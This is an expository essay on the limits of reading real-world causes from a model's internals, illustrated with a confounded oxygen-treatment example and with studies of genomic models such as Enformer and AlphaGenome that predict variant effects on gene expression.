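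$$P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{oxygen})) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{death} \mid \text{oxygen}, s) = 0.088$$

Looking inside the network can't correct this. Suppose that at another hospital all patients are equally ill and oxygen really does raise the death rate from 3.3% to 28.0%. If the records contain only oxygen codes and deaths, they would match the original hospital's, and training would produce the same network. Patching might show that one attention head accounts for the whole 24.7-point increase, and this would be true of the model in both cases.

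A randomised trial would resolve the ambiguity. If a coin toss decided who got oxygen, about 20% of patients in each group would have severe illness. A model trained on the trial would learn 8.8% and 11.6% without data on severity.

### When severity is in the record

If the record includes severity, a well-trained model can learn all four death rates. Deleting the oxygen code then raises the predicted risk by 10 points for a severe patient and by 1 point for a mild one, which matches oxygen's actual effect. The average increase depends on which patients the estimand covers. It is 2.8 points over all 1,000 patients, but 7.2 points over the 260 who got oxygen, because most of them are severely ill.

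This causal reading needs at least two assumptions. One is that no other confounder remains within each severity group. Suppose oxygen has no effect, and severe patients normally die 40% of the time. If one in six of the untreated severe patients was receiving end-of-life care and was certain to die, the death rate without oxygen would be

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\times 100\% + \tfrac{5}{6}\times 40\% = 50\%$$

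The table would look the same for severe patients, and oxygen would again seem to save one in ten of them. An analyst could not detect the mistake from the records unless they included end-of-life care.

The other assumption is that each group includes both treated and untreated patients. If every severe patient got oxygen, the data would contain no death rate for severe patients without it, and the model would have to extrapolate from the mild ones. A model that adds effects would predict 41%, because oxygen lowers the risk of mild patients by one point. A model that multiplies odds would predict 57%. Both would fit the data perfectly, but the true figure is 50%. In the original example, only 20 severe patients went without oxygen, so the standard error of their death rate is about 11 points, which is larger than the effect of oxygen on severe patients. More patients would reduce this error.

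Severity also has to be recorded accurately. Suppose the recorded severity is wrong for a random 10% of patients in each group. Adjusting for it gives a death rate of 16.4% with oxygen and 4.6% without, so oxygen still appears to increase deaths. A probe that read severity from a model's activations with 90% accuracy would be just as inadequate for this adjustment.

Adding everything in the record can cause the opposite problem. If oxygen saves lives by raising blood oxygen, and the record includes a blood oxygen reading taken after treatment, the model may predict survival from that reading alone. Deleting the treatment code would then leave the prediction unchanged, even though the treatment works. The adjustment should use facts settled before treatment. A sequence model trained on whole records does not distinguish these from later facts by itself.

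### When a learned variable can stand for a real one

Hospital records may reflect the severity of an illness only indirectly, through data such as breathing rate and drug codes. Causal representation learning tries to recover the variables behind such data. In the usual setup, as Joshi and colleagues describe it, real variables $c$ produce the observations $x$ through an unknown function, $x = g(c)$. The aim is to recover each variable in $c$, though possibly in a different order and in different units.

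Without further assumptions, observations are not enough to identify the real variables. Suppose $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent, normally distributed variables with equal variance. Any rotation of the two has the same distribution, so we can't tell from the data whether we have the real variables or a rotated pair. The missing information usually comes from data gathered under several interventions on the variables, or from pairs of examples that differ in only some of the variables.

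To see how pairs help, suppose that sentiment and topic each add to the text's vector along their own directions, $g_1$ and $g_2$. The difference between two texts is then

$$x' - x = (c'_1 - c_1)\,g_1 + (c'_2 - c_2)\,g_2$$

If an editor changes only the sentiment, the difference lies along $g_1$. If sentiment and topic always change together by equal amounts, every difference lies along $g_1 + g_2$, and the data can't separate the two. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs like these and provably recovers the variables that change, up to order and scale, but it also can't separate variables that always change together.

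Joshi and colleagues also note that nobody has a list of true concepts for a language model, so they prefer to ask what researchers can discover from a representation using the interventions available to them. That is a sensible goal for studying the model, but meeting it doesn't identify causes in the world. For example, a direction that tracks edits to the sentiment of a restaurant review identifies a property of reviews but doesn't explain why the customer was unhappy.

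Identifying a variable also does not show what effects it has. The oxygen code identifies the treatment perfectly, yet the model trained without severity still gets the effect backwards. To interpret a learned structure as real causes and effects, researchers need evidence for the links between the variables as well as for the variables themselves.

### Predicting differences between people from their DNA

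DNA models offer a good test of whether a model's mechanism reflects causes in the world, because laboratories can make a mutation and measure what happens. The order of events also helps, because a person inherits their DNA long before a blood or brain sample is taken. Gene activity in the sample therefore can't have caused the inherited sequence.

A variant is a place where people's DNA differs, often by a single letter. Gene expression is how much a cell uses a gene, which laboratories usually measure by counting the gene's RNA copies. Many variants outside a gene affect its expression. These variants are hard to identify because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, a correlation known as linkage disequilibrium. A variant that has no effect on expression can therefore predict high expression because people usually inherit it with one that raises expression, just as the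 oxygen code comes with severe illness.

Most models that predict expression from sequence are trained on a single reference genome, so they learn by comparing the DNA around different genes. Linkage disequilibrium can't bias these models, because the training data contains no variation between people. But their predictions about one-letter changes have to be based on differences between genes whose sequences have almost nothing in common letter by letter.

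Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, tested whether this works. They took DNA and expression data from 421 people and 3,259 genes known to have associated variants, and inserted each person's single-letter variants into the reference sequence. They then ran four models on the result and measured two kinds of rank correlation between predicted and actual expression:

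| Model | Across genes, within a person | Across people, for one gene |
|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.55 | Near 0 |
| Basenji2 | 0.51 | Near 0 |
| ExPecto | 0.52 | Near 0 |
| Xpresso | 0.32 | Near 0 |

A model can rank genes correctly by expression within each person and still get the differences between people wrong. Suppose one gene's expression is 101 in Ann and 99 in Ben, and another's is 9 in Ann and 11 in Ben. A model that predicts Ben's values for Ann and Ann's for Ben ranks the two genes correctly in each person, but it reverses the difference between Ann and Ben for both genes.

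The correlations average near zero, but many are strong, some positive and some negative. For a given gene, the sign of the correlation often differed between models, while its strength was more consistent. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can probably identify variants that affect expression but can't predict whether they raise or lower it. The models were no more likely to predict the right direction for genes with strong known associations.

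Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*, found much the same in brain tissue from 839 people. Across genes, Enformer's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with average expression. Across people, the correlation between predicted and observed expression averaged 0.01 over 6,825 genes. The correlation was statistically significant for 598 genes, but it was negative for 195 of these (33%). Among 184 genes with a known causal variant, 43% had negative correlations, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

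Genes whose expression has little to do with DNA explain only part of the low averages. PrediXcan, a simple linear method, fits one regression per gene, using the nearby variants that people carry. On 1,570 genes, its mean correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.02 for Enformer. But PrediXcan can do well by using any variant that people inherit along with the causal one, so accurate prediction across people doesn't show that a method has found the causes.

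Sasse and colleagues also used in silico mutagenesis to find which variants drove Enformer's predictions for 256 genes. For 85% of the genes, five or fewer variants explained the differences it predicted between people. Where Enformer got the direction of these differences wrong, almost all of the driving variants had predicted effects opposite in sign to their observed associations with expression. Linkage disequilibrium can affect those associations, so a mismatch is strong evidence of an error but not proof. Most of the driving variants also lay outside any coherent pattern that might suggest a protein binding site. The attributions seem to have revealed Enformer's mistakes about biology by describing the model accurately.

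Enformer did very well on one gene, *DDX11*. Its predictions correlated strongly with measured expression across people (r = 0.85), and it relied on the same variant that a separate statistical analysis had identified as the cause. If Sasse and colleagues had reported only this gene, Enformer would have seemed to identify causal variants reliably.

### Training on personal genomes

An obvious remedy is to train the model on differences between people. In *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026) continued Enformer's training on data from the genomes and blood samples of 670 people to produce Variformer. For people outside the training data, Variformer predicted expression of the roughly 300 training genes about as well as linear models did. Among variants with sizeable weights, it agreed with the linear model on the sign of the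 effect 97.4% of the time, up from 60.2% for Enformer. Because the linear model is fitted to associations in the data, this comparison measures agreement with those associations, not with true effects.

Variformer did no better than Enformer overall on genes that neither model had trained on. Longer input sequences didn't help, nor did raising the number of training genes to about 11,000.

Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, reached the same conclusion using the 421 people from the earlier study. They trained Enformer on pairs of people, asking it to predict the difference in a gene's expression between them. Here are the average correlations across people:

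| Test | Enformer | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar genes | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| New population, familiar genes | Not compared here | 0.17 |
| Unfamiliar genes | Baseline | Similar or slightly worse |

In the middle row, the model was trained on people of European ancestry and tested on Yoruba people from Nigeria. Rastogi and colleagues think its performance dropped mainly because it failed to identify which variants were causal. Variants that the model had never seen could explain some of the drop, but the share of such variants was only weakly linked to performance.

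Linkage disequilibrium explains why that would matter more in a new population. Suppose variant A raises expression by 2 and variant B does nothing, but everyone in the training data has both or neither. Models that give A and B weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all fit perfectly. For people in a new population who have only B, these models predict increases of 0, 1 and 2, and only the first is right. Training on personal genomes therefore gives the model examples of real variation, but also adds a source of confounding that the reference genome didn't have.

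But the fine-tuned model did more than memorise variants. It separated likely causal variants from others near the same genes better than the linear models did, and a version without Enformer's original training did much worse. Freezing most of Enformer's layers during fine-tuning had little effect on the results for genes used in training, so fine-tuning may mainly have adjusted the last layers and barely changed what the model had already learned about DNA in general.

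*BEND 2.0* (2026) found the same limit with much simpler models that are linear in the DNA letters. To measure what personal DNA added, it compared each fit with one in which whole genomes had been shuffled among people from the same population. The correct genomes improved the correlation by up to 0.062 for familiar genes on chromosome 22, but had no clear benefit in new gene regions. Since the linear models have the same limit, Enformer's architecture is unlikely to be its only cause.

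At least one result is a partial exception. In *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025) trained two versions of CLIPNET, a model that predicts where and how strongly cells begin copying DNA into RNA. They trained one on matched personal genomes from 58 people and the other on the reference genome. The two were almost equally accurate across different places in the genome, but the personal version was better at predicting the effects of variants, including ones it had not trained on. The reference version wrongly predicted no effect for 17% of the variants known to change the amount of copying.

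The advantage also held in reporter assays, though by a smaller margin. In these experiments, researchers build short pieces of DNA with each version of a variant, put them into cells and measure their activity. Because the researchers choose which version each piece carries, linkage disequilibrium can't explain a difference in activity between versions. This makes the result better causal evidence than a correlation across people.

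CLIPNET has an easier task than Enformer because it needs only about a thousand DNA letters around each site. He et al. suggest that to predict expression, a model must learn both what local sequences do and how a gene combines signals from many of them, some very far away. The model has only about 20,000 genes to learn this from. They propose modeling local effects accurately first, and their results give some support for that approach.

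### What newer models have changed

AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, takes a million letters of DNA as input and predicts thousands of measurements. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that it matched or beat the best other models on 25 of 26 tests of variant effects. Its predictions for 17,675 likely causal variants had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the variants' estimated effects on gene expression.

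That correlation fell to 0.10 when the signs were ignored, so most of the agreement came from predicting the direction of effects correctly. The model was poor at ranking variants by effect size. The older models seemed to have the opposite problem, although the comparison is loose because Huang and colleagues measured correlations across people. The test also covers only variants with detectable effects, and the "true" effects are statistical estimates from human populations.

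*AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* tested how well AlphaGenome predicts expression differences between people for 300 genes. AlphaGenome predicted the direction of these differences better than Enformer, with an odds ratio of 3.0. If this ratio compares the odds of a correct direction, an increase from 50% to 75% correct would produce it. For some genes, AlphaGenome's predictions correlated positively with measured expression where Enformer's correlated negatively.

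This is real progress on the main failure found in 2023, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (Murphy, Nagai and Koo, 2026) lists predicting the combined effects of variants in a personal genome among the model's remaining limitations. *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning* (Dubey and Shen, 2026) reviews many recent methods and finds that deep models still struggle to outperform linear ones at predicting gene expression across people.

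### The right letters in the wrong place

Another way to test whether a model has learned a process is to break one of the process's known rules and leave everything else the same. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) did this with promoters, the stretches of DNA where cells start copying a gene. Many promoters in the bacterium *E. coli* contain two short patterns, the −35 box and the −10 box, about 17 letters apart. An extra stretch rich in the letters A and T can offset a mutation that weakens the −10 box, but only if the stretch comes before the −35 box.

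Some of the benchmark's 650 sequences have a weak −10 box with the extra stretch in the right place. Others contain the same letters, but with the stretch moved to where it can't help. Cheng and Zhang compared the scores that five DNA language models gave to these sequences. A model that had learned the rule would consistently score the working arrangement higher, but the five models did so only 40% to 52% of the time.

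In the three models tested for a response to composition, scores rose steadily with the share of A and T, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Two of them, Evo2-1B and Caduceus, scored the misplaced stretch above the correctly placed one. A model that responds to composition could appear to detect the repair, because adding the stretch to a broken promoter also adds A and T.

For comparison, a simple rule with about 100 parameters gave the working arrangement the higher score 98% of the time. This was expected, because its designers had built in the correct positions. A version given only the required spacing and order still reached 92%. The test is therefore solvable, but both rules were given biological information that the language models had to learn from raw DNA.

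Nagai and colleagues offer a plausible reason for results like these. Only a few letters in regulatory DNA determine what it does, so a model trained to reconstruct DNA improves mostly by predicting the background. For example, a region's high A and T content helps the model predict every letter in it, while the rule about promoters helps with very few.

One reason for caution is that the scores measure how likely a sequence is under the model, which needn't match how strongly a promoter works. HyenaDNA and Caduceus were trained on the human genome, where genes don't use these bacterial promoters, so their failure is unsurprising. The test also used only 50 rearranged sequences, too few to rule out a modest preference for the correct position. Cheng and Zhang claim that larger models have a stronger bias towards composition, but the models they compare differ in design and training data as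 well as size.

### Extracting causal relations from a model's predictions

If a DNA model predicts how well two proteins bind to the same sequence, its predictions might show whether one protein's binding affects the other's. In *Deep mendelian randomization*, Malina, Cizin and Knowles (2022) tried to estimate such effects with a method from genetics.

Ordinary Mendelian randomisation uses inherited variants as natural experiments. To learn whether a protein in the blood causes a disease, for example, researchers find a variant that changes the level of the protein and check whether people who carry it also have a different risk of the disease. Diet and income can't have changed a person's inherited DNA, so they are less likely to confound the comparison. For a variant $Z$, a supposed cause $X$ and an outcome $Y$, the simplest estimate is

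$$\text{effect of } X \text{ on } Y = \frac{\text{effect of } Z \text{ on } Y}{\text{effect of } Z \text{ on } X}$$

If a variant $Z$ raises $X$ by 2 and $Y$ by 1, the estimated effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 0.5. The method assumes that $Z$ changes $X$, that $Z$ is unrelated to anything that confounds $X$ and $Y$, and that $Z$ affects $Y$ only through $X$.

Deep Mendelian Randomization uses the model's predictions in place of data from people. It runs in silico mutagenesis on a sequence, keeps the mutations that clearly change the predicted binding of protein $X$, and compares the predicted changes in $X$ and $Y$. It then combines the estimates from many sequences. A version of the method called MR-Egger allows for some mutations that also affect $Y$ directly.

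Malina and colleagues tested this on simulated DNA, where they had set the true effects. They trained new networks in each of 50 simulations per scenario, and the average estimates were accurate. But when a third, hidden protein influenced both of the others through its own pattern in the DNA, the estimates tended to be too low and the confidence intervals for individual sequences became less reliable. This is because a mutation can then also change the hidden protein's binding, which breaks the method's assumptions.

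They then applied the method to BPNet, a model that predicts the binding of four proteins involved in reprogramming cells. The estimates agreed with some relationships that biologists had already proposed, which is encouraging, and suggested new ones that are still hypotheses.

The ratio describes the relationship the two proteins would have if the predicted effects of mutations were correct and the assumptions held. It doesn't describe a pathway inside the network from one protein to the other, because the network calculates both binding values from the DNA and doesn't use its prediction for $X$ as an input to its prediction for $Y$. If the model got the sign of one of those mutation effects wrong, as Enformer often does for expression, the estimated relationship would also have the wrong sign. BPNet's task is more local than Enformer's, so its signs may be more reliable, but that has to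 be checked separately.

### Links inside a model compared with links inside a cell

*Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) directly compares causes in a model with causes in the world. The study used Geneformer and scGPT, which read a cell as a list of its active genes. Kendiukhov switched off sparse autoencoder features one at a time, measured the change in every later feature, and recorded 96,892 links between features.

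The links were highly reproducible as facts about the models. When Kendiukhov repeated the analysis on different numbers of cells, the links found in both runs always had the same sign, and their sizes correlated at 0.97 or higher.

To compare them with biology, Kendiukhov matched each feature to the genes that activated it most, then looked at experiments in which researchers had suppressed a gene and measured the others. The model's links predicted the direction of change in more than half of cases, but this was almost entirely because both sets of changes were mostly negative. If 85% of predictions and 55% of real changes are negative, unrelated predictions will have the right sign

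$$0.85 \times 0.55 + 0.15 \times 0.45 = 53.5\%$$

of the time. The links beat such a baseline by only 0.03 percentage points in one type of cell and 0.35 in another. The size of a link had almost no relationship to the size of the real effect.

The links did contain some biological information. Pairs of genes connected in the model were about twice as likely as expected to include one whose protein binds near the other. A feature's most active genes are only a rough stand-in for whatever the feature represents, so the experiment may have missed some real relationships. Still, it shows that a precise, repeatable effect inside a model may reveal little about the direction of an effect in a cell.

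### What can support a claim about the world

A model's effects are most likely to be real when its training data came from experiments. In the oxygen trial, the coin toss removes the confounding before the model is trained, and reporter assays do the same for DNA. Even then, the causal claim applies only to conditions like those of the experiment. When Rastogi and colleagues added assay data on more than 200,000 variants to their fine-tuning, predictions of gene expression across people did not improve. This may be because the assays used 200-letter pieces of DNA outside their normal place in the genome.

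With observational records, a causal claim depends on valid adjustment for confounders. Justifying that adjustment requires knowledge of how doctors choose treatments or how people inherit variants, because a good model fit doesn't show that the adjustment is valid. Studying the network can reveal some problems, such as a prediction that relies on a blood reading taken after treatment, but not a confounder that left no trace in the data.

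The remaining option is to treat the model's predictions as hypotheses and test them with new experiments. Nagai and colleagues want researchers to do this routinely, choosing experiments that probe a model's weaknesses and using the results to improve it. If an experiment confirms that a mutation raises expression, it supports the claim about that mutation, however the model arrived at its prediction. To justify trusting the model's untested predictions, researchers should test a range of mutations, including some predicted to have no effect, and report how often the model got both the direction and the size right. A test limited to successes like *DDX11* would have missed the genes for which Enformer's predictions were in the wrong direction.
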